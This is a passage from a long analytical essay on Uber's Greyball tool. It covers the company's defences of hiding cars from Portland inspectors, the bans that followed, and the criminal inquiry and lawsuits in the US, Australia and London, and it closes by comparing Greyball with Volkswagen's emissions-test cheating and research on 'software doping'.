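Uber first defended Greyball in a statement that Isaac printed in his article of 3 March 2017. The company said the program refused rides to people who were violating its terms of service, such as people who wanted to hurt drivers, competitors who wanted to disrupt its business, and opponents who colluded with officials on secret "stings" to entrap drivers. Over the following weeks, Uber and its lawyers added that the technology had ordinary business uses and that Uber had barely used it in Portland.

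In this statement, Uber mentioned officials only as partners of its opponents. It did not mention inspectors who ordered rides as part of their job, although officials held 16 of the 17 accounts that Uber had tagged in Portland.

### Violating the terms of service

A company can normally turn away customers who break its rules, and in December 2014 Portland did not yet explicitly prohibit ride-hailing companies from refusing rides to officials. If the inspectors were violating Uber's terms, Uber could argue that it had treated them like anyone else who violated them.

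It is doubtful that officers investigating Uber were violating its terms. Uber's American terms in this period limited riders to personal use of the app and prohibited them from using it fraudulently or to cause a nuisance. The personal-use rule arguably excluded an officer on duty, but it would also have excluded a consultant on her way to a client, and in July 2014 Uber launched a service for companies that wanted to pay for their employees' rides. The rule makes more sense as a ban on reselling rides.

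The ban on fraud fits a little better, because an undercover officer hides his purpose. But he pays the fare, and the driver gets what he was promised. An officer who opened an account under a false name would be harder to defend, since Uber had a legitimate interest in knowing who its customers were.

Uber's own figures also count against this defence. Most of the people Uber tagged in Portland requested no rides while it was using Greyball there. They may have opened the app and looked at the map, but that is hardly a violation. Uber seems to have tagged them because of who they were and what they might do next.

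Even a clear violation would have justified only closing the account. A company that enforces its terms usually tells the customer, who can then object or stop. Gore-Coty preferred greyballing to bans because users would not know Uber had excluded them.

### Protecting drivers

Uber's safety argument is much better. Isaac reported attacks on drivers in France, India and Kenya, and an attacker with an Uber account could use the app to find his next victim. Deceiving him also has an advantage over banning him, because a banned attacker knows he needs another account, while one who sees ghost cars may waste time waiting for a car that doesn't exist.

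None of this applies to a city inspector. An inspector might ticket a driver or impound the car, which could cost the driver weeks of earnings, but neither is an assault. Some of Uber's managers may sincerely have seen blocking inspectors as a way to protect drivers, but Uber could have protected them from fines by paying the fines, as it sometimes did, or by waiting for a permit.

Uber told the Times that hiding drivers from people who might harm them was still Greyball's main use. In Portland, protecting drivers from attack cannot have been the main use, because officials held nearly all of the tagged accounts and there is no sign that Uber considered any of these officials violent.

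The Portland figures don't show how Uber used Greyball elsewhere, though. They cover two weeks in one city, where Uber had just launched without permits and inspectors were the most obvious threat to its business. Uber might have tagged a completely different set of accounts in a city where taxi drivers were beating up its drivers. In London, where Uber had a licence, it told the regulator that none of its British tags was illegitimate.

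Uber's claim could be true even if it had blocked inspectors almost everywhere it launched illegally. Suppose it had tagged 16 officials in each of 50 cities, and 5,000 people elsewhere who had threatened drivers (the 50 and the 5,000 are invented). Officials would account for 800 of 5,800 tags, or about 14%. Protecting drivers would be the main use, but Uber would still have obstructed the authorities in 50 cities. To test the claim, outsiders would need a worldwide count of tags and the reason for each, which Uber has not published.

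### Stings and entrapment

Uber complained that its opponents were working with officials on stings and that the officials were entrapping drivers. The first accusation was plausible in some places. Taxi companies had a strong incentive to report Uber's drivers, and officials who relied on those reports could end up enforcing the law mainly for the benefit of Uber's competitors. But regulators are allowed to act on a competitor's complaint, and the complaint does not make the driver's conduct legal.

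The second accusation depends on the meaning of entrapment, which is narrower in law than in everyday speech, where it can mean any trap. American federal courts ask whether a government agent induced the crime and whether the defendant was already disposed to commit it. Oregon's statute excuses a person if an official, or someone cooperating with one, induced him to do something he had not contemplated and would not otherwise have done. Under the statute, merely giving someone an opportunity to commit an offence is not entrapment.

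An officer who orders a ride through the app gives the driver little more than an opportunity. An UberX driver who has switched on the app is already waiting to carry strangers for money. He receives the officer's request in the same form as any other and can decline it. If he accepts, he is doing what he would have done for the next customer.

English judges considered a very similar situation in *Nottingham City Council v Amin* (1999). Two plain-clothes officers flagged down a taxi in an area where its driver was not licensed to pick up passengers, and he drove them to their destination for a fare. A magistrate excluded the officers' evidence, but the High Court held that he should have admitted it, because the officers had not pressured the driver.

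An inspector who begged a driver who had already refused, or who invented a medical emergency, would be going too far, and the driver would have a much better argument. None of the accounts of the Portland inspections describes anything like this.

Uber's accusation of collusion has some legal relevance because, under Oregon's statute, a taxi company's employee who pressured a driver could have entrapped him if acting at the city's request, but not if acting alone. Jenner & Block's letter about drivers abroad, which Elvidge summarised for the London court, attributed the apparent entrapment to competitors, which is closer to the case of an employee acting alone.

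Entrapment is also normally a defence to a criminal charge, whereas the penalties Portland issued to Uber after its first weekend were civil. A driver who faced a charge could have raised the defence in court, where a judge or jury would have heard what the officer did. By preventing the ride, Uber prevented anyone from examining whether an inspection was fair.

### Ordinary uses of the same technology

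On 8 March 2017 Sullivan said Uber had used the technology to protect drivers, deter people who violated its terms, test new features on employees, run marketing promotions and prevent fraud.

There is little reason to doubt that Uber used Greyball in these ways. Software companies routinely show selected accounts a different version of a product, for instance to test a new button on their own staff before releasing it to customers. The company keeps a list of accounts, which its servers check to determine which version to send. This need not mislead the people who receive the altered version, since employees know when they are testing a feature, and a promotion is useless if customers cannot see it.

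Elvidge also told the London court that Uber had originally developed Greyball to make legitimate changes to the app for certain users without disrupting everyone else's view. His account of the tool's origin differs from the two that Isaac and the Washington Post reported. Elvidge worked in Britain and Ireland and did not say how he knew, so his account is not clearly more reliable than the others.

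The ordinary uses do not justify turning the technology on inspectors, any more than a locksmith's honest work justifies a burglary.

Uber could use the word "greyballing" in two senses. The Los Angeles Times reported that Uber's letter to Portland defined it as showing some customers a different version of the app from the one most customers see. By that definition, a promotion counts as greyballing, and the tool's typical use sounds harmless. The Los Angeles Times also reported that Uber's attorneys said the company had not used the program in Portland since April 2015, but Willamette Week understood from the letter that Uber still used the technology for marketing and drivers' safety. The two statements are easiest to reconcile if the attorneys used "Greyball" to mean only the blocking of riders.

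### "Exceedingly sparingly"

In the same letter, Uber's attorneys wrote that the company had used the program "exceedingly sparingly" in Portland, which is true when measured against all of Uber's customers.

But Uber was trying to stop inspectors, and a city has few of those. Tagging thousands of people in Portland would have turned away customers for no reason. A short list of accounts, nearly all held by officials, is what one would expect if Uber had targeted inspectors carefully. Uber also refused every request it counted from the tagged accounts, so it was not sparing towards the people on the list.

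The short period of use isn't good evidence of restraint either, because the city's lawsuit forced Uber to stop operating. By the time Uber returned, it had a permit and much less reason to block inspectors.

### The argument that the taxi rules were unjust

Some people instead defended Uber's conduct by arguing that the taxi rules were wrong, because cities limited the number of cabs and so protected existing companies from competition at passengers' expense. They thought that officials who enforced these rules were doing harm, and that a company that got around the rules was helping the public. Schmahl, the manager in the Munich case, hinted at this view when he sent the Washington Post the quotation about unjust laws.

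The argument has some merit. Portland's council changed its rules to admit Uber and Lyft within five months of Uber's illegal launch. It might have moved more slowly if Uber had asked for permission and waited to launch until it was granted.

Uber also made a more modest argument, that taxi rules did not apply to it. According to BikePortland (2014), the company argued at its launch that it was only a digital platform connecting passengers with independent drivers. If Uber believed this, it had good reason to want a court to decide the question, and a completed undercover ride would have provided a convenient test case.

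When Portland sued Uber, Mayor Charlie Hales defended the rules. According to *US city of Portland sues Uber* (2014), his main concern was public health and safety, which he said the state had made cities responsible for, and he also thought it was unfair to taxi companies that Uber ignored the rules. The fairness argument persuades only people who think taxi companies should have had to follow those rules. The safety argument is harder to dismiss, because some of the rules protected people who had never agreed to take a risk on Uber.

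Uber's insurance policy in Portland provided $50,000 of cover while an UberX driver was on the way to collect a passenger, BikePortland reported. That was double the $25,000 per person that Oregon required of private motorists, but half of what Uber had agreed to provide in Seattle as part of a deal to operate there legally. Charley Gee, a personal injury lawyer, told the site that $50,000 would pay for "an ambulance ride, a night in the hospital and a few doctors". A cyclist who had never used the app could have faced the remaining bills after being hit by an UberX driver.

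A person can accept that the old rules were bad and still object to Greyball. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public act, because its purpose is to persuade the majority to change the law. Uber did some of this when it launched openly in Portland and asked its riders to lobby the city. But Greyball was secret, so an inspector who saw an empty map learned nothing about what was wrong with the permit rules. Uber also avoided the penalties that people who openly break a law usually expect to face.

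In May 2017, Portland's officials said they fully supported more transport options but needed everyone in the industry to be "playing by the rules", according to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Portland City Council intending to subpoena Uber next week*.

### From defence to ban

Within five days, Uber stopped defending its use of Greyball on regulators. On 8 March, Sullivan announced that the company was "expressly prohibiting its use to target action by local regulators going forward" and reviewing how it had used the technology. He did not say that the earlier use had been wrong. He warned that fully enforcing the ban would take "some time" because of how Uber's systems were configured.

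This warning suggests that Uber had no central way to turn off the tags on officials. If employees in many cities had added tags for different reasons, Uber would have had to work out which ones belonged to regulators. Sullivan did not say when Uber would finish, so for a time outsiders could not know whether an official's account was still tagged.

Portland wanted a firmer promise, so in their letter of 15 March, Wheeler and Saltzman required Uber to commit in writing that neither it nor its drivers would ever use Greyball "or any similar software tool" to evade regulators. They warned that Uber could lose its permit if it did not cooperate with their investigation. The letter is reproduced with the City of Portland's *Instructions for Production of Documents and Response to Requests for Information*. According to the Portland Bureau of Transportation, Uber's lawyers replied on 21 April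 that the company would never make a similar effort to evade regulators.

By then Uber had turned Sullivan's announcement into a corporate policy, dated 7 April 2017. According to Uber London Limited's written argument to the London court in 2018, the policy prohibited employees from tagging accounts to change how vehicles appeared in the app, or using similar techniques, to interfere with official enforcement. Employees who broke it would face disciplinary action.

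The policy was broader than the ban of 8 March in two useful ways. It covered official enforcement in general, and so presumably the police, while Sullivan had mentioned only local regulators. It also covered similar techniques, which would include a geofence like the one Uber's staff had proposed in Denmark to block everybody near a police station.

Uber also changed its systems so that employees needed a manager's approval and the legal department's clearance to apply such a tag. Apparently the software had not required this before, so the lawyers may never have seen the names of the people employees tagged.

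The new procedure depended on managers and lawyers, the same kinds of people who had allowed the old practice. Managers had wanted officials greyballed, and the lawyers, if Isaac is right, had approved. But it is harder to sign off on a particular inspector's account after the company has prohibited the practice, and the manager and lawyer who did so would be answerable for the decision.

Uber remained combative after changing its policy. Willamette Week reported that on 28 April 2017, the day Portland published its audit, Bryce Bennett complained that the investigation had become "so politically charged" and accused Commissioner Fish of making "baseless claims". Uber had admitted a week earlier that it had blocked the city's inspectors.

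A year later, Uber apologised to Portland's council. In a letter of 16 April 2018, its regional general manager, Alejandro Chouza, acknowledged "certain missteps" since December 2014 and admitted that the company had at times fallen short of Portland's standards of collaboration and transparency (the letter appears in Uber's *Turning a page in Portland* (2018)). But he did not list the missteps, as Willamette Week's *Seeking a Fresh Start, Uber Issues Apology Letter to Portland Leaders* (2018) pointed out. The apology could therefore cover Greyball without Uber admitting again that it had used the tool.

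### The shutdown and who confirmed it

Uber London Limited told the court that by June 2018 Uber had turned off the Greyball function worldwide and was removing the old tags. The company presented this as proof that it took the matter seriously, because it was giving up the tool's legitimate uses too. Those uses were probably less important than its 2017 defence had implied, or Uber had found another way to test features and run promotions.

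Removing the old tags was a sensible precaution, because they could have taken effect again if anyone had turned the function back on. But the tags were also the most direct record of whom Uber had targeted. Unless the company kept a copy, deleting them would have made it harder to establish how many officials it had blocked. Uber's lawyers did not tell the court whether it had kept one.

The evidence for the shutdown comes almost entirely from Uber. Its lawyers relied on a statement by Elvidge, who had no responsibility for the global software and was giving evidence in a case that Uber badly wanted to win. But a false statement to the court would have been very dangerous for a company trying to prove that its regulator could trust it.

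Transport for London raised no objection. Its written argument said the issues behind its 2017 refusal, including Greyball, were in the past and no longer a concern, because Uber had either dealt with them or stopped the conduct. This was a meaningful concession from a regulator that had spent months pressing Uber for answers. But it did not say that its staff had inspected the software, and its main interest was in London.

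Uber also appointed the law firm Linklaters to review whether the London company's new compliance systems worked. The review could have found a problem in London, but it was not an audit of Uber's software in other countries.

Portland was in a better position to check, at least for its own city. When it subpoenaed Uber in May 2017, it demanded the playbook, the software that altered the app and any documents describing "the business purposes" of Greyball, according to the City of Portland. The documents about business purposes could have shown whether Uber's managers discussed violent attackers or city inspectors when they decided to use the tool. Saltzman said in September that Uber had complied and that the city did not believe the company was still greyballing anyone, but he said this nine months before Uber told the London court about the shutdown.

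Portland did not release all the records it received. Willamette Week and Reuters requested them and appealed for the rest, but in November 2017 the county's district attorney, Rod Underhill, ruled that the city could withhold the remaining records as trade secrets, "unconditionally exempt from disclosure", according to Willamette Week's *District Attorney Rod Underhill Rules Uber’s Greyball Technology and Playbook* (2017). The headline suggests that the withheld records included a playbook, although Saltzman had understood Uber to say that there wasn't one.

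## The criminal inquiry and the lawsuits

The American criminal inquiry into Greyball led to no public findings. The civil suits revealed more, especially in Australia, where a judge ruled that Uber could not keep its legal advice about greyballing secret from the taxi drivers suing it.

### The federal inquiry

Reuters' *Uber Is Under Investigation By the Justice Department* reported on 4 May 2017 that the inquiry into Greyball was criminal. One unnamed person said a grand jury in Northern California had subpoenaed documents about how the tool worked and where Uber had used it, and a second confirmed the criminal investigation. A grand jury decides whether there is enough evidence to charge someone, and a subpoena for evidence does not mean that charges will follow.

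The Washington Post confirmed the story through one unnamed person, who may have been one of Reuters' sources. The Los Angeles Times carried the Post's report, which said the Justice Department had told the Post that it does not confirm or deny possible investigations. ABA Journal's *Following lawsuit and embarrassing viral video, Uber hit with DOJ investigation* said the department had "announced" the investigation, which is probably a mistake.

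Portland's transportation bureau had already disclosed that federal prosecutors had contacted the city, so the evidence that an inquiry existed does not depend on unnamed sources. The evidence for a grand jury subpoena, and therefore that the inquiry was criminal, does come from them. Isaac's report on the inquiry also connected Philadelphia with Greyball, but that does not establish that prosecutors had contacted officials there.

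Uber's board also hired the law firm Shearman & Sterling to investigate, according to three of Reuters' sources. Uber later told London's regulator about an investigation by a different firm, Jenner & Block, so it may have commissioned two investigations or changed firms.

In April 2019, Uber published a prospectus for its first public sale of shares, in which it had to warn investors about legal risks. It disclosed "criminal inquiries" by the Justice Department, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Says Outcome of Criminal Inquiries Could Hurt Business*. Fox Business' *The Latest* (2019) identified one as an investigation into how Uber had covered up a 2016 data breach. The plural "inquiries" is consistent with an open inquiry into Greyball but does not establish that there was one.

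There is no public record of a charge, a settlement or a formal end to the Greyball inquiry. Prosecutors normally have five years from an offence to bring federal charges. That period ended in December 2019 for the refusals in Portland and by March 2022 for anything Uber did before the Times exposed the tool, so a charge is now very unlikely.

Prosecutors can drop a case without explaining why, so dropping this one does not mean they thought Uber had done nothing wrong. Uber had already admitted blocking Portland's officials. The prosecutors' main difficulty may have been finding a federal law that the company had broken.

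Marietje Schaake, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, questioned the European Commission about Greyball after the Times report, but it is unclear how the Commission answered. After the 2022 leak, *Meetings with Uber* (Cuffe, 2022) asked about the Commission's own contacts with the company. Members can use such questions to obtain information, but not to compel Uber to produce documents.

### Analysis: was Greyball a federal crime?

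Prosecutors never publicly identified the crime they suspected, and Reuters reported that the nature of any violation was unclear. How the statutes apply to the known facts is therefore a matter of interpretation, and someone with access to Uber's records might reach a different conclusion.

**Computer fraud.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Greyball ran on Uber's own servers, which Uber was authorised to use. The only other computer involved was the inspector's phone, and he had installed the app himself and allowed it to send his location.

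Prosecutors could have argued that Uber exceeded that permission when it used the data to work out who was a police officer. Reuters noted that Uber's searches of card details and social media might have gone further than its terms of service suggested. But the Supreme Court rejected this kind of argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to search a licence-plate database, against his department's rules. The court held that he had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database and the statute does not cover using it for a bad reason. By the same logic, Uber would not have violated this part of the statute by misusing location data that an inspector had allowed it to receive.

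*Van Buren* probably made little difference to the inquiry. The federal appeals court for California and other western states had already interpreted the statute much the same way in *United States v. Nosal* (2012), so prosecutors in San Francisco faced this obstacle from the start.

Another part of the statute punishes people who deliberately damage a computer by sending it code or commands, and "damage" includes making information unavailable. The empty map would be hard to call damage. It kept information from the inspector, but that information was on Uber's servers and had never been on his phone, which worked normally and displayed what Uber sent.

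The statute fits another secret Uber program, "Hell", better, because that program allegedly collected information from another company's computers. *Irving Firemen's Relief & Retirement Fund v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (Gould, 2021) summarises allegations that Uber created fake rider accounts with its competitor Lyft and used them to track Lyft's drivers and prices.

The main federal obstruction statutes protect federal proceedings. One covers proceedings before a department or agency "of the United States", and another covers "official proceedings", which mostly means those of federal courts, grand juries, Congress and federal agencies. Uber obstructed Portland's inspectors in the everyday sense of the word, but a city inspector ordering a car outside a concert hall was not taking part in any of these proceedings. Another federal statute prohibits obstructing state and local law enforcement,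 but it applies only to schemes that protect illegal gambling.

Prosecutors can also charge people with conspiring to defraud the United States, which includes using deceit to impede a federal agency, even if the government loses no money. This charge might have fitted well if Uber's staff had agreed to show a federal inspector an empty map, but it does not cover deceiving a city government such as Portland's.

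The same prosecutors' office later prosecuted Joe Sullivan, the security chief who had announced the ban on greyballing regulators. In October 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the Federal Trade Commission by concealing Uber's 2016 data breach while the agency was investigating the company's data security.

State law was more promising. Oregon makes it a crime to intentionally hinder the administration of law by means that include "physical or economic interference or obstacle". Whether a false map counts as such an obstacle is debatable. Prosecutors there also normally have only two years to charge such a misdemeanour, and the Times exposed Greyball more than two years after Uber used it in Portland.

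The federal wire fraud law prohibits using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. Uber deliberately sent false information electronically, but it would be harder to prove that the company was trying to take property from the regulator.

In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), prosecutors accused a lawyer of hiding his interest in a video-poker business from Louisiana's licensing authorities. The Supreme Court held that an unissued licence is not the state's property, because the state's interest in choosing who may run such a business is regulatory. Portland's interest in deciding who could carry passengers was also regulatory.

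Portland also paid inspectors who spent an evening trying to catch cars that never came. Their wages were the city's money, but *Kelly v. United States* (2020) makes it hard to base a fraud case on them. In that case, New Jersey officials had closed access lanes to a bridge to punish a mayor, claiming to be conducting a traffic study, and public employees had spent paid time on the scheme. The Supreme Court held that the cost of their time was incidental because the officials' aim was to control the lanes. Uber's aim was similarly to avoid inspections, and it gained nothing from wasting the inspectors' time.

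Prosecutors' best argument would have been that Uber was trying to avoid paying money it owed. In *Pasquantino v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of smugglers who had evaded Canadian liquor taxes, because a government's right to collect taxes is property. Reuters reported that Uber told Portland it had used Greyball because it was "deeply concerned that its driver-partners would be penalized financially". That sounds like an admission that it was trying to avoid fines.

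But a tax on imported liquor is due when the liquor crosses the border, while a driver owes no fine until an official catches him and imposes one. Greyball prevented the debt from arising, so it is doubtful that Uber deprived the city of property. A prosecutor would have a stronger case over unpaid permit fees, if city law made them due as soon as a company began operating.

Wire fraud seems the most arguable of the three kinds of charge, though still weak. It was stronger when the inquiry began, because the Supreme Court did not decide *Kelly* until three years later. The property problem would also disappear if the victims were Uber's investors, who had given the company billions of dollars.

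### The investors' suit

In September 2017, a pension fund for firefighters in Irving, Texas, sued Uber and Travis Kalanick, alleging that Uber had misled investors by concealing illegal practices, including Greyball. The fund had invested in Uber through a partnership in February 2016. It sued on behalf of investors who had bought shares in four private offerings between 2014 and 2016, which raised more than $10 billion.

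The district judge, Haywood Gilliam, dismissed the first version of the complaint in 2018. He wrote that it "lumps together" several scandals and had only a "vague and attenuated connection" to the fall in Uber's value, according to Insurance Journal (2018). The fund revised the complaint, and he dismissed that version too. On 19 May 2021 three appeal judges unanimously upheld the dismissal.

The fund had to show that Uber's alleged deception caused its loss. Investors usually do this by showing that a lie raised the price of their shares and that the price fell once the truth came out. Uber's value fell by about 30% from its 2016 peak, but the fund blamed more than 60 misstatements and at least eight scandals, including sexual harassment claims and a lawsuit over self-driving cars. It did not show how much of the fall any of them had caused.

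The fund's own evidence hurt its case. It submitted a chart of large investment funds' valuations of Uber's shares, and every fund on it had kept its valuation the same or raised it after the Greyball story broke. Some of these funds may have been slow to react, since Uber's shares did not trade publicly and the funds had to estimate their value. Even so, the chart suggests that professional investors did not think the news had made Uber much less valuable.

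Gilliam had also ruled that the fund had not adequately alleged any false or misleading statements. The appeal judges did not decide that point, because the failure to show a loss was enough to end the case. At this stage American courts assume a plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Gould's description of Greyball in the ruling is not a finding about what Uber did.

### Boston's taxi companies

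Taxi companies had a more obvious loss, because Uber was taking their customers. Several in Boston sued Uber for unfair competition. In *Malden Transportation, Inc. et al v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts dismissed their antitrust claims but let the unfair-competition claims proceed.

Uber won at trial in 2019. The judge found that it had not behaved egregiously and had relied on city officials who approved its app, Courthouse News reported. An appeals court upheld the judgment in August 2021, holding that Uber had not competed unfairly under Massachusetts law, according to Justia's *Anoush Cab, Inc. v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2021).

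The judgment was about competition between businesses, so it did not settle whether Uber could lawfully deceive an inspector. It also raises a question about Isaac's report that Uber used Greyball in Boston, because Uber had less reason to hide from city officials if they had approved of the app. Perhaps individual police officers were still ticketing drivers, or Uber began using Greyball there before officials had made their position clear.

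### Uber's legal advice in Australia

The most revealing lawsuits were in the Australian state of Victoria. Nicos Andrianakis, a taxi driver, led a class action against seven Uber companies on behalf of taxi and hire-car drivers, owners and operators in four states. Taxi Apps, the company behind the taxi-booking app GoCatch, brought a similar case. Both plaintiffs alleged that Uber had conspired to harm them by launching UberX in 2014 with unlicensed drivers, which was then an offence in all four states. Uber denied the main allegations.

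Uber had to disclose its internal documents, but it withheld many of them, making more than 12,000 claims that material was confidential legal advice. Under Victorian law, a client loses the right to withhold legal advice if the advice was "in furtherance of" an offence. Matthews (2022), in *Andrianakis v Uber Technologies Inc & Ors*, had to decide whether that exception applied.

The claimants had already obtained enough documents to describe Uber's methods in some detail. They said Uber had greyballed suspected enforcement officers, and cited internal documents with titles such as "Global V-TOS Program" and "Hack the Police". They also cited a dozen documents on "blackout geofences" around enforcement officers' buildings, the technique Uber's staff had proposed in Denmark. The Australian documents suggest that these geofences were an established part of Uber's methods, although the judge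 did not have to decide how often Uber had used them.

Some of the emails suggest Uber knew that taxi laws applied to it. Western Australia's transport minister reminded Uber of the licensing rules shortly before UberX launched in Perth. An employee wrote that the minister was not condoning Uber breaking the law, "which we will do when we launch X". Another manager had proposed launching in Victoria "disguised as carpooling" to delay the regulator, but the regulator was not deceived.

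The claimants also said Uber had spent at least $4.29 million on drivers' fines and related fees in Australia over three years because its staff worried that enforcement would scare drivers away.

Uber argued that the claimants had not identified a single driver or trip, and so could not show that any advice had furthered a particular offence. It also warned that the exception could eliminate the right to consult a lawyer about enforcement. Taxi Apps' barrister replied by comparing Uber to a burglar who asks a lawyer whether the police could use his phone to prove that he was at a given house. The barrister argued that the advice would help the burglar commit burglaries even if he had not yet chosen a house.

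Matthews largely agreed with the claimants. She wrote that the way Uber had launched the service made offences by unlicensed drivers "a certainty", and that Uber was asking its lawyers "how can I avoid being caught" rather than whether its conduct was legal. Advice about greyballing and geofencing therefore furthered the drivers' offences, and Uber could not withhold it. The exception covered advice from 23 January 2014 in Victoria and from 14 April 2014 in the other three states.

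Uber appealed and lost in October 2022. The appeal judge, John Dixon, also held that the exception should apply from earlier dates, according to *Uber appeal fails to prove misconduct exception* by Maurice Blackburn, the law firm running the class action. He distinguished advice that helps a client continue or conceal misconduct from advice about the consequences of something already done, which stays confidential. In a later dispute over almost 150 documents, Uber was allowed to withhold most of them, Lawyerly reported.

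These rulings are stronger evidence than a complaint because judges examined Uber's documents and heard its objections. But the claimants needed to show only reasonable grounds with some basis in fact, a lower standard than at trial. The offences in question were driving passengers without a licence. Matthews held that advice about greyballing furthered those offences, but did not hold that greyballing was itself an offence.

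The ruling also gives some support to Isaac's report that lawyers had approved the tool. Taxi Apps said six of the disputed documents appeared to deal with greyballing. Uber evidently involved its lawyers, but the ruling does not show whether they approved the practice, warned against it or only explained the risks.

### A settlement and a trial

The class action never reached trial. According to McGuirk's *Failed Australian rideshare app accuses Uber of illegally operating service*, Uber agreed in March 2024 to pay A$272 million to settle it. The Supreme Court of Victoria's *Andrianakis v Uber Technologies Inc and Others (Settlement Approval)* (2024) records that on 2 December 2024 Matthews approved both this settlement and the settlement of a related class action led by Jamal Salem.

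A judge who approves a class settlement decides whether it is fair to the people it binds, not whether the allegations are true. By then, much of the dispute was over who would share the money. TaxiPoint reported that the court admitted 140 of the 6,476 people who had missed the registration deadline and asked to join. The size of the payment suggests that Uber saw a serious risk of losing, but does not show how much of that risk came from Greyball. The claimants could have based most of their case on the unlicensed drivers.

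Taxi Apps did not settle, and its trial opened two weeks after Uber agreed to pay the taxi drivers. On 25 August 2025 the court rejected its conspiracy claims, according to the law firm Robinson Gill. To win, Taxi Apps had to prove that the Uber companies had agreed to act unlawfully with intent to injure it. A company can break the law to win customers without intending to injure a particular competitor, even if it knows the competitor will probably suffer.

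The judge, Lisa Nichols, nevertheless described some of Uber's conduct as "wrong and unconscionable", Insurance News reported. Another law firm, QLD Business Property Lawyers, wrote that the court had called the misconduct "pervasive and systemic", and that Uber had tried to evade detection while running an unlawful service. Those remarks carry more weight than the 2022 ruling on legal advice because they followed a full trial, but they describe Uber's Australian launch in general and are not a specific finding on Greyball.

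### The London cab drivers' claim

In London, about 13,000 drivers of black cabs, the city's traditional taxis, also sued Uber. The High Court ruled on 19 October 2026 that they had waited too long to sue, according to *Uber beats London cabbies in £340m court battle* (Koopman, 2026). *Uber Wins Bid to Dismiss £250 Million Black Cab Driver Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) gave a lower figure for the claim, probably because it left out a linked claim by former minicab businesses, which *Uber Defeats £340M Claim From UK Cab Drivers* (Law360) included in its total.

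The claimants alleged that Uber had obtained its London licence by giving Transport for London misleading information. Uber denied this. They sued in 2024, and Uber argued that the six-year time limit had expired, according to InternetUA's *Uber заявив про відхилення позовів лондонських таксистів на £340 млн* (2026). As reported, the case was about how Uber got its licence, not Greyball, and the ruling on the time limit did not establish whether Uber had misled the regulator.

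Time limits are a particular problem for people who have been deceived, because they may not know they have a claim. If a defendant deliberately concealed the relevant facts, English law can postpone the start of the six-year period until the claimant discovered them or could reasonably have done so. Anyone in England with a claim based on Greyball would have struggled to argue that they could not have known about the tool after March 2017, when it was front-page news.

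## How targeting inspectors differs from detecting a test

Greyball became public while Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests was still in the news. The law professor Ryan Calo compared the two within a week, as Hackett reported in *The Latest Victim of Uber's Disruption May Be Itself* (2017). Both companies used software to give the authorities a false picture. Volkswagen's software did this when it detected a test, no matter who was running it. Greyball did it to particular people's accounts, even when they weren't carrying out an inspection. To catch such software, an authority has to know whether it detects tests or identifies people's accounts.

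### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits these emissions and measures them mainly with laboratory tests. The car stands on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets its wheels turn in place, while a driver follows a prescribed sequence of speeds. The urban sequence lasts 1,372 seconds, or about 23 minutes, and anyone can read it in the federal regulations.

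Publishing the sequence makes results comparable between cars, but it also shows manufacturers exactly what a test looks like. On 18 September 2015 the EPA sent Volkswagen a notice of violation explaining how the company had exploited this. The engine software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Steering helped identify a test because nobody needs to steer a car on rollers. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emissions controls fully, and at other times it switched to settings that weakened them. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

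Greyball targeted particular people, whereas Volkswagen's software responded to test conditions, whoever was driving. A Volkswagen ran clean if its owner put it on rollers and followed the published test speeds, but polluted as usual if an EPA inspector drove it home from the laboratory. With Greyball, a tagged inspector in Portland could not get a ride during an inspection or after a concert on his night off, while an untagged rider outside the same hall could.

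Volkswagen also needed its tests to take place and go well, because it couldn't sell its cars without the EPA's approval, whereas Uber wanted to prevent inspections. It had no permit in Portland in December 2014, so a completed inspection could only hurt it. This difference in aims is separate from how each company recognised the authorities, since a licensed operator could identify inspectors in order to send them its best drivers. Portland's transportation bureau later checked for this.

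### The difference in symbols

Let x be what a user asks of the system, such as pressure on a car's accelerator or a request for a ride from a certain street. Let y be what an outsider can observe, such as the exhaust or the cars on the map. In Volkswagen's case

y = g(x, c),

where c is 1 if the car is undergoing a test and 0 if it is not. In Greyball's case

y = g(x, a),

where a is 1 if the person holding the account is an official whom Uber wants to avoid and 0 if not.

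Changing the person and the situation separately can show whether software is targeting inspectors or detecting a test. The table assumes that each company's software identified its target correctly.

| Who is using it, and how | Volkswagen diesel | Uber with Greyball |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector, during an official check | Clean exhaust | No ride |
| Inspector, in everyday use | Dirty exhaust | No ride |
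| Ordinary person, copying the official check | Clean exhaust | Ride |
| Ordinary person, in everyday use | Dirty exhaust | Ride |

Volkswagen's results change with the situation and Uber's with the person.

Neither program had access to the true value of c or a. The car inferred c from its sensors, and Uber's employees judged a from what they could find out about the account holder. Many of the practical differences between the two systems come from how each company made its guess.

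### Software doping

Computer scientists study both kinds of deception under the name "software doping". In *Facets of Software Doping*, Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues (2018) call a program doped if its manufacturer has hidden something in it that intentionally favours a particular party, against the interest of society or of the user. Their examples include Volkswagen's cars, phones that run faster when they detect a benchmark, and printers that refuse compatible cartridges from other makers. According to *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), doping differs from a bug partly because the manufacturer intends the behaviour that the other side considers wrong.

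Barthe and colleagues distinguish "doping by discrimination", which fits Greyball well, from "doping by switching", which fits Volkswagen, though they do not discuss Uber. A printer that discriminates checks the brand of its cartridge before it prints. The brand is a parameter, already settled when the user makes a request, like the tag on an Uber account. An engine that switches compares the accelerator's position with the values used in the test, so its behaviour depends on the input.

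D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017), in *Is your software on dope?*, turn these ideas into definitions. They treat a program as a function S that takes a parameter p and an input i and returns the set of possible outputs, S(p)(i). The program is "clean" if

S(p)(i) = S(p′)(i)

for every standard input i and for any two parameters p and p′ that the program ought to treat alike.

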